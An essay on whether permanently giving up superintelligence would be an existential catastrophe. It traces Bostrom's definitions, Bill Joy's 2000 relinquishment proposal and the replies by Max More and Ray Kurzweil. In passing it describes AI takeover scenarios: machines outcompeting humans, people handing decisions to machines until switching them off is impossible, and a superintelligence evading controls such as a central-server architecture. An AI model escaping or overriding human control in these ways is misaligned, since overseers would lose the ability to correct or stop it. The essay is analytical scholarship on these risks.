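# Permanently giving up superintelligence as an existential catastrophe

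## What it means to give up superintelligence for good

A superintelligence is a machine or other intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Humanity could decide never to build one, in which case governments would forbid the work and researchers would turn to other things. Such a decision is usually called relinquishment, which means deliberately leaving a technology undeveloped or no longer pursuing the knowledge that leads to it. Relinquishment is permanent if people never reverse it, either because they do not want to or because they no longer can.

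Existential risk is the risk that something ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. Suppose that humanity gives up superintelligence and then lives on Earth in peace for a million years, healthy and content, until some natural cause kills everyone. In all that time, people never gain the ability to build a superintelligence. On the standard definitions, which go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, this humanity has suffered an existential catastrophe, which puts its fate in the same broad category as extinction from an engineered plague next year.

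The million years in the story have to end without civilisation ever gaining the ability to build superintelligence, because a late start loses little on this way of counting. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, called a delay of even several million years "brief". A civilisation that could easily and quickly build superintelligent machines, but didn't, would not have fallen short in Bostrom's sense, because having the ability is enough. Relinquishment as people usually propose it stops the research, so civilisation never gains the ability.

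### Who was discussing this around 2000

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) requires a superintelligence to be an intellect that beats the best human brains at scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as well as at calculation. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and they do many things worse than one person does. The scientific community cannot hold a conversation, for example. Bostrom argued that superhuman artificial intelligence would probably arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

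Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces the first clear statement of why we should expect so much from superintelligence to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design better ones still. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". If Good was right, a decision about superintelligence is also a decision about most of the inventions that would have followed it. The same power makes the machine dangerous. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

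Many of the people who took these prospects seriously were transhumanists, who believe that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, involuntary suffering and limited intelligence. According to the anthropologist Abou Farman's encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* (2022), the movement's core idea is that a mind is information underneath the biochemistry. Anyone who accepts this can easily believe that a computer could house a mind, including one much better than ours.

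Around 2000 these people belonged to a few overlapping circles. Max More and Tom Morrow had founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and its mailing list introduced many readers to transhumanist ideas. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, James Hughes describes the Institute's outlook as libertarian and contrasts it with the liberal democratic World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce set up in 1998. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had started the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things atom by atom.

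The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized these ideas with his 1999 bestseller *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected exponential progress to let people merge with machines, resist disease and think faster. But according to a news story that the Foresight Institute relayed in *Kurzweil's predictions at nanotech conference*, a graduate student in the audience called this "the most hideous message that has been proposed in human history".

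Bostrom's history is an insider's account, but outside scholarship describes transhumanism similarly. Apolline Taillandier's *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) treats cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence together as transhumanist projects, using mainly American sources from the 1960s onward. Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* includes reducing existential risk among the ideas through which transhumanists came to picture the future.

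The best-known proposal for relinquishment came from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who moved among these people. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in April 2000, Joy called for humanity to give up several dangerous technologies and dated his unease to the day he met Kurzweil in autumn 1998. *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000), a message that the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded that spring, lists both men and the roboticist Hans Moravec for a Stanford symposium on machine intelligence.

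Seven weeks after the symposium, the Foresight Institute held a weekend gathering in Palo Alto, which it advertised in *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000) as a meeting of 200 people. Its theme was "Confronting Singularity", meaning a point past which technology changes human life so much that forecasts fail. The programme, *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), included a workshop on whether to embrace technological advances or relinquish the development of certain technologies. Another workshop started from the assumption that human-level AI was likely within five to thirty years, by design or by accident, and its organiser found it hard to see how anyone could contain the result. The announcement that John Grigg forwarded to fellow extropians in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute* (2000) named Joy and Drexler among the people expected. Bostrom presented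 an early version of his paper on existential risk at the next year's gathering, in April 2001, and he thanks Joy for discussions in the published text. So the call to give up technology and the definition that counts giving it up for good as a catastrophe came within about two years of each other, from people who were talking to each other.

### What the word "relinquishment" leaves open

Two people who agree to give up superintelligence may have different ideas of what that covers, how long it lasts, whether anyone can undo it, and who consents to it.

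Giving up a technology can mean banning a single design or abandoning whole fields. Bostrom discussed national laws against a specific destructive version of nanotechnology. Joy's proposal was far wider. Max More, in his reply *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, took it to cover genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology and robotics, with all their associated fields. Bostrom defined superintelligence by what it can do, so a ban on one kind of computer program would leave other routes open, such as copying a human brain into a computer and speeding it up. Ruling out superintelligence itself would require closing every route, which probably means giving up all advanced AI and perhaps some neuroscience too.

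A relinquishment can last for a fixed term, until some condition is met, or forever. In a conditional example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, a laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a large range of objects to atomic precision, at a time when destructive self-copying robots are much easier to build than any defence against them. Bostrom would want states to restrict the uses of assemblers only until reliable defences are in place.

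Whether the decision can be reversed is a separate question from how long its makers intend it to last. A parliament may ban a technology forever, and its successor may repeal the ban ten years later. Superintelligence could also be lost for good without anyone choosing to give it up permanently. Suppose states agree to a fifty-year pause, and in the thirtieth year a war destroys the world's industry. The survivors cannot rebuild because earlier generations have already used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals. Bostrom listed this kind of depletion among the things that could make a collapse final.

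Relinquishments also differ in how much consent they involve. In the assembler case, Bostrom hoped that most nations would sign up willingly, and he would have the others persuaded if possible and forced only as a last resort. For a fully imposed relinquishment, he pictured a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world, protects itself against revolt through surveillance or mind control, and permanently stops technological progress. Even if everyone alive voted for a permanent relinquishment, it would not be fully voluntary, because it would bind all later generations, who had no say.

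Under this definition, a humanity that permanently fails to gain these abilities has suffered an existential catastrophe, whether it chose this after long and peaceful debate or lives under the surveillance state. The peaceful million years are the hard case because most people can see without a definition that a permanent world tyranny is terrible.

### Classification, evaluation and feasibility

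Arguments about permanent relinquishment often run three claims together:

1. It is an existential catastrophe, according to the definitions.
2. It would be bad.
3. Nobody could bring it about.

The first is a matter of classification, which one settles by checking the case against a definition. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that, because of the way he had defined existential risks, a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. In 2013 he made clear that an existential catastrophe, as he defines it, need not be bad all things considered. He used "purely descriptive criteria" to identify the cases in which humanity survives without developing fully, and he allowed that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. A person who was sure that superintelligence would kill everybody could therefore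 agree that never building it is an existential catastrophe and still vote for never building it.

The distinction is hard to hold on to because "catastrophe" ordinarily means something terrible. A reader who accepts the label has half accepted the second claim, that giving up superintelligence for good would be terrible, before hearing any argument for it. Such an argument has to cover what humanity would lose, who would lose it, and what would probably have happened otherwise. Bostrom argued that an advanced civilisation could use its abilities to create vast numbers of long and fulfilling lives, so missing the chance to do so looks like an enormous loss. One can reject that argument and still accept the classification, or accept the argument and reject the classification.

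The third claim is about politics and engineering. In 2002 Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance. How much this matters depends on the technology. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may work well enough even if some people break it, but a single breach of a ban on robots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. In 2013 he made a similar point about giving up dangerous lines of research: every state might have to join, since a single defector could undo the benefits. These judgements could change if surveillance improves, because a ban would then be easier to enforce.

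In his reply to Joy, More made two separate objections, that relinquishment is "unworkable" and that it is "ethically appalling". Either could be true without the other. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* sums up the replies to Joy more generally: bans are unrealistic, they would deprive people of great benefits, and they might increase the danger by driving research underground or to less hesitant parts of the world. A critic can warn of both lost benefits and underground research, but the same ban can't lead to both, because the benefits are lost only if it works and research goes underground only if it fails.

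If no ban can last, then permanent relinquishment is not much of a threat, and people who worry about existential catastrophes should focus on other risks. Bostrom's own estimates are consistent with this. In 2002 he thought humanity was much less likely to survive with its development permanently blocked than to go extinct in a sudden disaster. In 2013 he added that the longer the period one considers, the less likely it is that technology stays at a middling level throughout. Writers who call relinquishment both impossible and catastrophic should explain whether they object to the attempt or to its success.

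### Whose loss counts

The second claim also depends on a dispute in moral philosophy about people who do not exist yet. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total, and the well-being of people who would otherwise never have existed counts equally. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for how they affect particular people, usually those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, failing to create a happy person harms nobody, because that person never exists to miss out.

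Suppose an island has ten happy inhabitants. In one future, they live out their lives and have no children. In another, their own lives go just as well, and they have a hundred descendants whose lives are equally good. The second future is eleven times as good on the total view, but no better on a person-affecting view, because the ten fare the same in both and the hundred would have no complaint if they were never born.

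In his 2013 paper, Bostrom reasons mainly from a simple version of the total view, which he assumes without trying to settle the dispute over it. On that view, a delay of several million years can be called brief because it removes only a little of the total value, while permanent relinquishment removes most of it.

On a person-affecting view, delay becomes catastrophic much sooner, because for people alive today a delay of eighty years is nearly the same as a permanent one. In 2002 Bostrom considered the idea that a good future is good in large part because many people now alive get to share in it. About 150,000 people were dying every day. If the idea is right, then without a breakthrough in extending life, or widespread freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, even a smooth transition to a far more advanced humanity eighty years later would count as an existential disaster, because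 almost everyone alive today would have missed it. Bostrom left open whether to accept the idea.

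## Bill Joy's proposal of 2000 to give up dangerous technologies

When Joy called for relinquishment, he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had helped to found, and programmers knew him for his work on the Unix operating system and the Java language. He had spoken on the subject in October 1999, in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the Academy later published in its bulletin as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He said that people might well create artificial intelligences exceeding human intelligence within a century, and he asked for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become. The essay of April 2000 grew out of that talk and added the proposal to give up dangerous technologies.

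### Why these technologies seemed worse than the bomb

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. All three depend on computing power. Until 1999 he thought that computer chips might stop improving in about 2010, but then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits built from single molecules had become practical. Joy now expected that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this might be enough for a robot as intelligent as a person.

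He compared these fields with nuclear weapons and was alarmed by two differences, one of which was self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus or a microscopic self-copying machine can turn into billions. In the accident that nanotechnologists called "gray goo", such machines would spread like pollen and reduce all living things to dust within days.

The other difference was that Joy expected the new technologies to take little besides knowledge to build. Nuclear weapons take rare materials and closely guarded information, so only states have built them. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), an interview from a few days after the essay came out, Joy predicted that within twenty or thirty years "crazy people" would be able to design new diseases and build them on their own computers. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

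Joy made a different argument about robots, and took much of it from two other writers. The roboticist Moravec expected robot industries to compete so hard for matter, energy and space that people could no longer afford what they needed to live, much as mammals from North America wiped out most of South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents. The second writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called his actions criminally insane but saw some merit in a passage of his that Kurzweil had quoted. In it, people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide.

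In both stories, firms and governments keep choosing the better machine, and no terrorist or laboratory accident is needed. So the danger in the essay that comes closest to superintelligence doesn't depend on dangerous recipes reaching the wrong people, and keeping the recipes secret would do little to prevent it.

Joy thought that markets would push all three fields forward. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories, whereas companies were competing to develop the new technologies for profit. He saw no profit in publicising the dangers. The work also advances in small steps, each sensible in itself, so there is no obvious moment to stop.

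### Why he saw no alternative

Joy proposed relinquishment after rejecting the alternatives. Some people had suggested that humanity spread into space quickly enough to survive a disaster on Earth. He objected that this would abandon nearly everyone, and that the emigrants would probably face the same problems.

Others wanted to build defences. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would work like an immune system for the biosphere and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself. He thought shields against engineered diseases and robots would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he added that a defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones, while an attacker needs only one to get through. He saw "limiting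 our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" as the only realistic course.

The short list of alternatives weakens Joy's argument by elimination. He said little about defences against particular threats. His objection to Drexler's shield is plausible because the shield would itself consist of powerful replicators, but he gave no comparable reason to think that a vaccine is as dangerous as the plague it prevents, and he later invested in vaccines himself.

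### The extinction estimates

Joy cited two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie had concluded that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 percent. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", though he remarked that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy added that neither estimate included the many terrible outcomes short of extinction.

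These numbers are weak evidence about the size of the risk. Joy did not say what period Leslie's 30 percent covers, and a 30 percent risk over one century is far more alarming than the same risk over ten thousand years. Leslie also seems to have had many kinds of danger in mind, so it is unclear how much of his figure comes from the three fields that Joy wanted to limit. Kurzweil's phrase fits any risk below a half. Both men gave personal judgements, and Joy reported no calculation behind either.

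In a footnote Joy mentioned that Leslie's figure would rise substantially if one accepted the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. If humanity survives for a very long time and colonises the galaxy, people alive today are among the earliest 0.001 percent of all humans who will ever live. Carter thought we should be reluctant to believe that our position is so exceptional, which gives us some reason to expect that humanity will not last that long. The argument provides only a reason to raise existing estimates, not an estimate of its own. Joy had called it controversial in his Academy talk.

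Joy most needed a comparison between the risk if research went on and the risk if humanity tried to stop it, but neither source contained one. Kurzweil looked at his own odds and wanted research to continue. Still, someone who thinks the danger is anywhere near these figures has a strong reason to look for alternatives, and Joy's case doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Lessons from two kinds of weapon

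Joy drew his warnings from the example of the physicists who built the atomic bomb. They began because they feared a German bomb but carried on after Germany surrendered, which Joy attributed mostly to momentum. Before the first test, they worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, a hundred thousand times smaller than the risk Joy cited from Leslie.

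After the war an American report proposed that states hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy regarded this as a form of relinquishment. A plan based on the report went to the United Nations in June 1946, but it failed, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb. The main lesson Joy drew was that a race is very hard to end once it begins, so any agreement has to come before it.

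Joy took hope from the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made unilaterally and without preconditions. In his account, the government realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy, so a country could make itself safer by not inventing them. International treaties followed on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

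The same reasoning applies to any technology that is hard to invent and easy to copy, which is how Joy saw nanotechnology and intelligent robots. The precedent is weaker in other ways. The United States gave up biological weapons but continued biological research, so the case supports banning an application better than it supports limiting knowledge. Few companies stood to lose a market when the United States gave up these weapons, whereas Joy stressed how lucrative the new technologies would be.

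Compliance with the 1972 treaty was also poor. In the Los Angeles Times article *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, Charles Piller called it "a thin reed" for Joy's argument. Iraq and the Soviet Union had ignored their obligations, and the treaty allows defensive research, which is nearly identical to offensive research.

### How he would have enforced it

Joy thought that checking compliance would be difficult but possible. Nuclear programmes were fairly easy to inspect because tests are conspicuous, radioactivity is measurable, and civilian and military uses are reasonably separate. In the new fields, a forbidden project may look much like a legitimate one, and he expected verification to be harder the more alike the two were.

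Joy therefore wanted a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with checks on computer networks as well as in laboratories. Companies would have to open their work to inspection, presumably in return for new kinds of intellectual property protection. He admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action and that many would resist.

Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so seriously harmed them. He endorsed a call by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. At a conference in Maine, Joy suggested such an oath for every scientist, and The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* reported that a London group had already written one. But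 an oath restrains only people who intend to keep it, and much of Joy's fear was about people who would not.

### What he left vague

Joy never listed the technologies he wanted to give up. In genetic engineering, his main concern was the power to create a plague. He did not want to give up the whole field, since he thought rice with added vitamin A was probably good if its makers took proper care.

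Joy stated no similar limit for robotics and AI. He thought an intelligent robot would be only a small step from a species of robots that make evolved copies of themselves, and he suggested that it was arrogant to design a "replacement species" when people had so much trouble making simple things work. These views suggest that he would have set the limit below human-level intelligence, which would also rule out superintelligence. He nevertheless continued to design software.

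Readers interpreted the scope of Joy's proposal differently. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More took him to mean giving up whole fields, while the introduction to Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) describes a proposal to give up research on self-replicating technologies.

Joy was no clearer about how long relinquishment should last. He wrote that certain knowledge "is too dangerous and is best forgone", which sounds permanent, but he spoke to Walker of agreeing that there was no need to rush, which sounds like a delay. Bostrom, in the assembler example, would lift the restrictions once reliable defences existed. Joy thought the defences would be as dangerous as the weapons, so if he was right, that condition would never be met. He hinted at another condition when he wrote that these powers would trouble him much less if humanity had gained more collective wisdom, but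 he didn't say how anyone could tell when it had.

A later generation could repeal the kind of ban Joy described, but it could not reverse the release of a deadly organism, which he told Salon you "probably can't call back". This is a good reason to wait when in doubt, but it doesn't determine how long to wait.

Joy hoped that humanity would agree on what it wanted, but his best precedent was a decision by one government, and the inspections he proposed would have applied even to people who objected. When Salon asked him who should control the technology, he named no one and instead listed seven ways in which it would be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, including the speed of progress and the difficulty of foreseeing results. At Harvard in May 2000 he again did not propose a governing body, according to Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*, but he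 said that clearer laws might be necessary, and perhaps a constitutional amendment to separate speech from computer code that works as a weapon.

He also wavered over whom to restrain. He told Salon that he wasn't worried about commercial companies, because supervising many firms was at least conceivable, unlike supervising every person in the world. In his conversation with Walker the same year, he worried less about a lone megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen and disastrous outcome. A rule that keeps dangerous tools inside licensed companies would help guard against individuals but do little to prevent a company from causing a disaster by accident.

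### From giving up knowledge to managing risk

In August 2000 Joy published a more detailed plan in the French newspaper *Libération*. *Gare aux robots cinglés* (2000), roughly "Beware of crazy robots", proposes stricter measures for more dangerous technologies. Joy wanted an oath for scientists, public debate to assess new technologies, and compulsory insurance so expensive that companies would choose safer methods. Extremely dangerous work, such as research on the smallpox genome, would continue in secure laboratories under international control, even when a company was paying for it. He proposed banning only a few technologies outright, such as "unlimited" nanotechnology.

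Despite the title, Joy proposed no specific rule for robots. He wrote only that, before creating more powerful and intelligent machines, humanity would have to decide whether it wanted to go on existing. He also expected that people could end material poverty in less than a century if they overcame the risks. His plan did not amount to renouncing advanced technology, and it would not obviously prevent humanity from reaching its potential, though a permanent ban on all advanced AI, robotics and nanotechnology probably would.

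Dixon (2000) reported in *Our Technological Future* that Joy was speaking on the subject at least once a week that autumn. Dixon found little practical advice in Joy's work beyond relinquishment, a criticism that fits the essay better than the French article.

In *A recipe for destruction* (2005), published in the *New York Times*, Joy and Kurzweil protested against American health officials' publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 million people. An excerpt in the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* shows that they asked scientific organisations to agree internationally on limits to such publications. They also wanted a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses, although Joy had dismissed defences five years earlier as too late and too dangerous.

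Joy continued to believe that some knowledge should stay secret. According to Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research*, Joy told the journalist Jon Gertner that guilds of scientists should have the authority to limit access to dangerous ideas. This would restrict who may know something, whereas in his essay he had proposed that some things should not be discovered at all.

The interview in Huang's *How much do we need to know?* (2006) is milder still. Instead of regulation, Joy now preferred insurance, which would make the most dangerous products too expensive to sell. He thought that handling some information differently could greatly reduce the risk with little loss of innovation. His investment firm had raised 200 million dollars for biodefence and pandemic preparation, including new vaccines. He looked forward to another hundredfold improvement in computer chips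 and did not mention intelligent robots. Asked whether the human race would survive the next hundred years, he said he did not believe it would go extinct, "though we could make a pretty big mess".

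## The transhumanist answers to Joy

Max More and Ray Kurzweil both answered Joy within the year, agreeing that the new technologies were dangerous but rejecting his remedy. In his May 2000 reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, More wrote that people had paid less attention to runaway superintelligence than to nanotechnology, and that both were far more dangerous than genetic engineering. Kurzweil replied in October and remarked that he often ended up defending Joy's forecasts against sceptics.

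### More's case that it would fail

More argued that relinquishment would fail and that the attempt would make the world more dangerous. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Relinquishment needs the cooperation of every government, company and hidden group in the world.
2. The technologies promise cures, wealth and military power, so some of these will refuse.
3. Responsible people would then give the technologies up, while those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition" would keep them.
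4. That is more dangerous than a world in which responsible people have them too.

He called this "unilateral disarmament" and thought the chance of a successful global ban was practically zero. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster instead, so they would have defences ready against attacks and accidents elsewhere.

His evidence that people would refuse was the spread of nuclear weapons, which the world had failed to prevent even though the weapons are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. But fewer than ten states had them by 2000, so the controls had partly worked.

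Joy could reply that he wanted a universal ban with inspections, not a partial one. He was still open to the charge of disarmament, because his best precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, pointed out that the Soviet Union and several other countries secretly expanded their weapons programmes after signing the 1972 treaty. But the United States had kept its biological research and could still prepare defences, so More's objection is stronger against giving up knowledge than against giving up a weapon.

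With superintelligence, the objection depends on whether the builders can control what they build. A careful society that builds first and can control its machine may be able to protect itself from a reckless society. But being first gains it nothing if it can't control the machine, which would then be as dangerous as anyone else's.

More hoped people could avoid this problem by merging with the machines. He advised connecting computers to human organisations and bodies so quickly and continuously that no separate machine species would arise. But he didn't explain why a machine that needs no human body would develop slowly enough for people to keep up with it.

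### More's case that it would be wrong

More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal held that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and may win an eternity in heaven. Similarly, Joy seemed to think that giving up a few technologies was a small sacrifice for a better chance of survival. More accepted that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it required little sacrifice and drastically reduced the odds of extinction, but he thought neither condition held.

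He noted that implants were restoring people's hearing and sight, and argued that if humanity gave up the new technologies, billions would go on dying of diseases those technologies could end. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction of humanity", one person at a time.

The phrase makes two different losses sound alike. When people die of old age, others live on and have children, but extinction leaves no survivors or descendants. The comparison is more reasonable on a person-affecting view, because people alive today lose their lives either way.

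Much of this loss comes from how broad a ban More had in mind. Joy did not want to give up all of genetic engineering, and a hearing implant does not require a machine more intelligent than people. A ban on superintelligence alone would give up only what superintelligent machines would have added, though that could still be a great deal if I. J. Good was right about the inventions that would follow the first one.

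More also wrote that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he said, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress. He cited Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who asks how man shall be overcome, while cautious people ask how man may be preserved. *The Extropian Creed* describes More's philosophy as a mix of Ayn Rand's anti-statist individualism and a Nietzschean disregard for ordinary morality.

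More's view is close to the idea behind Bostrom's later definition, that humanity can survive and still lose what matters. But More did not call such a future a catastrophe, compare it with extinction, or say how much extra risk of extinction he would accept for the sake of progress. A reader might agree with him if relinquishment cut the risk from 50 percent to 49 percent, but disagree if it cut the risk to 1 percent.

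Even someone who values progress above survival may have reason to delay, because extinction would end progress too. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 50 percent risk of extinction, and that waiting a century would reduce the risk to 10 percent. Someone who cared only about the growth of knowledge should wait, because waiting raises the chance of a long future of discovery from 50 to 90 percent and delays it by only a century. If the wait never ended, the same person would have good reason to go ahead despite the risk. More's claim is therefore an argument against permanent relinquishment, and may even favour a temporary one. He never distinguished between the two, and Joy had not been clear about which he wanted.

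Joy was also defending more than survival. He drew on the Dalai Lama's ethics of compassion and responsibility for others, and he questioned whether more technological power would make people happier. More's only comment on this was that six billion people would not read the Dalai Lama and go along with the plan.

### How much to give up

Kurzweil wrote that relinquishment "at the right level" was part of a responsible policy, and that he and Joy differed only over its "granularity", meaning how finely to draw the line. Joy seems to have taken this in good spirit. In a comment at the front of one of Kurzweil's later books, Joy recommended the book to people who, like him, disagreed with Kurzweil about the balance of promise and peril.

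In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) considered different views of how much technology to give up. Kaczynski would renounce all of it. The writer Bill McKibben thought that humanity had enough technology and should stop developing more. Others would give up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil rejected all of these as too broad.

Kurzweil thought a field was the wrong thing to ban because it has no clear edges. Miniaturisation in every industry leads to nanotechnology, for example, and many projects pursue it for different purposes. He even quoted with approval Kaczynski's argument that nobody can keep modern medicine without the chemistry, physics and computer science that support it. He added that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. But this last argument applies only to a country or company that stops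 alone, because nobody falls behind if everyone stops.

Kurzweil's alternative was fine-grained relinquishment, or giving up particular dangerous designs while the field goes on. One of his examples was the Foresight Institute's guideline that nanotechnologists should not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which machines have to get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server, so their operators can stop them from multiplying.

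These rules would help prevent accidents, but Kurzweil admitted that a determined attacker could get around them, much as people had removed the copy protection from music files. He also made two exceptions to the Foresight guideline. He expected that defensive machines would eventually have to copy themselves in the wild, and so would probes sent to other planetary systems. The first exception is awkward because it allows the kind of machine the guideline was meant to prevent.

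Kurzweil asked whether society should tell millions of people with cancer that it was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology, but Joy had not proposed that. In *Fukuyama on Bill Joy's relinquishment*, Molloy (2001) passed on to the extropians a question in which an interviewer described Joy's target as technologies "so dangerous that we judge it better if they are never available". Nearly all of medicine falls outside that description. Kurzweil's objection to limits on the pursuit of knowledge was stronger, since Joy did want those limits.

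A ban on superintelligence alone could count as fine-grained, because most uses of AI would go on. Kurzweil would not have agreed, because he thought that brain research, better algorithms and faster computers made AI at and beyond the human level inevitable. The line would also be harder to draw than the one in the Foresight guideline, which separates machines that can copy themselves in the wild from those that cannot. A program might pass from very capable to superintelligent without any obvious moment for an inspector to step in.

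### Tyranny and underground research

In 2000, Kurzweil warned that broad relinquishment would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. In his later book, he added that only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop progress on so many fronts. He argued that even this government would probably fail to remove the danger, because hidden laboratories would favour destructive uses and responsible researchers would lack the tools to develop defences. Max More had announced a similar objection, that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but he left the argument for a separate reply.

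A ban could be both oppressive and ineffective. A government can imprison thousands of people and still miss the laboratory doing the dangerous work. It could also close universities and hospitals, depriving patients of their treatments, while terrorists carried on.

The objections that a ban cannot work and that it would create a lasting tyranny are harder to combine if the worry is that humanity never builds superintelligence. If hidden laboratories succeed despite the ban, people have lost their freedom, perhaps for a long time, but the technology still arrives. A tyranny can keep it away forever only if the ban works. A critic can still fear both outcomes as alternatives, with, say, a 95 percent chance that the ban fails and a 5 percent chance that it locks in a permanent dictatorship. The argument then depends on how likely each outcome is, and neither More nor Kurzweil estimated the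 chance of a permanent dictatorship.

Kurzweil thought a totalitarian world was unlikely because cheap communication spreads power. He wrote that when hardliners attempted a coup against Gorbachev in 1991, a secret network of fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers did more to defeat them than Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank. But in the same chapter, he expected that a government or an extremist group could one day put trillions of undetectable nanobots into a population's water and use them to monitor and even control thoughts. A dictatorship with such tools might be much harder to overthrow than the Soviet one.

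Kurzweil also wanted a good deal of surveillance. He expected people to have software running in their bodies and brains by the 2020s and thought governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. He supported preemptive action against some threats too. Joy's inspections look less extreme beside this programme, and both men's plans involve a loss of privacy.

Whether a ban on superintelligence alone would need a police state depends largely on the equipment required to build a superintelligence. If an ordinary computer is enough, inspectors would have to watch every home, but if it takes a large and expensive installation, they would only have to watch a small number of sites. We cannot tell which is true from Kurzweil's argument about stopping hundreds of scattered projects in three fields.

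### Defences, and where they run out

Joy had dismissed defences as too late and too dangerous. Kurzweil answered with the example of computer viruses, which copy themselves and were once feared as a threat that would destroy the networks. Programmers kept developing protection against new viruses, and he estimated that the damage was much less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers. In the book he added that this happened in an almost unregulated industry, because the people who needed the knowledge could get it. He wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, starting with antiviral medicine.

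The software example supports relying on defences against attacks that people can survive. Software protection improved by trial and error, after attacks had done harm. But Kurzweil wrote in the same chapter that nobody can rely on trial and error against existential risks.

His own account of a nanotechnological attack shows why. Destructive nanobots might spread quietly around the world for several weeks until they made up one part in a thousand trillion of the carbon in living things. They would then need only about fifty doublings to multiply a thousand trillionfold. At a hundred seconds per doubling, an estimate he took from the nanotechnologist Robert Freitas, this would take less than ninety minutes. A defence would have to be in place beforehand and work the first time.

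Kurzweil therefore wanted a planetary immune system of defensive nanobots. Joy objected that it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. Kurzweil replied that the human immune system sometimes does the same, and nobody would be better off without one. This is a good answer to the claim that a risky defence is never worth having, but an autoimmune disease kills one person at a time, while a failure of the planetary system could kill everyone. In an imagined dialogue in the book, Charles Darwin suggests that a hacker could turn the defenders into attackers, and Kurzweil replies that "we'll have to be careful about that".

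For each danger, Kurzweil expected the next technology to provide the defence. Nanotechnology would end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI, his term for AI at or above the human level, would eventually end the threat from malicious nanobots. No later technology would protect people from strong AI, as he acknowledged: "Intelligence is inherently impossible to control." The broadcast architecture would fail because an intelligent machine could find a way around it.

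He suggested that people promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in their own societies, in the hope that machines developed there would share these values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he wrote. He also favoured open markets, in which each small improvement has to win customers' acceptance. But customers can only judge how a machine behaves while they are using it, which is little evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed them.

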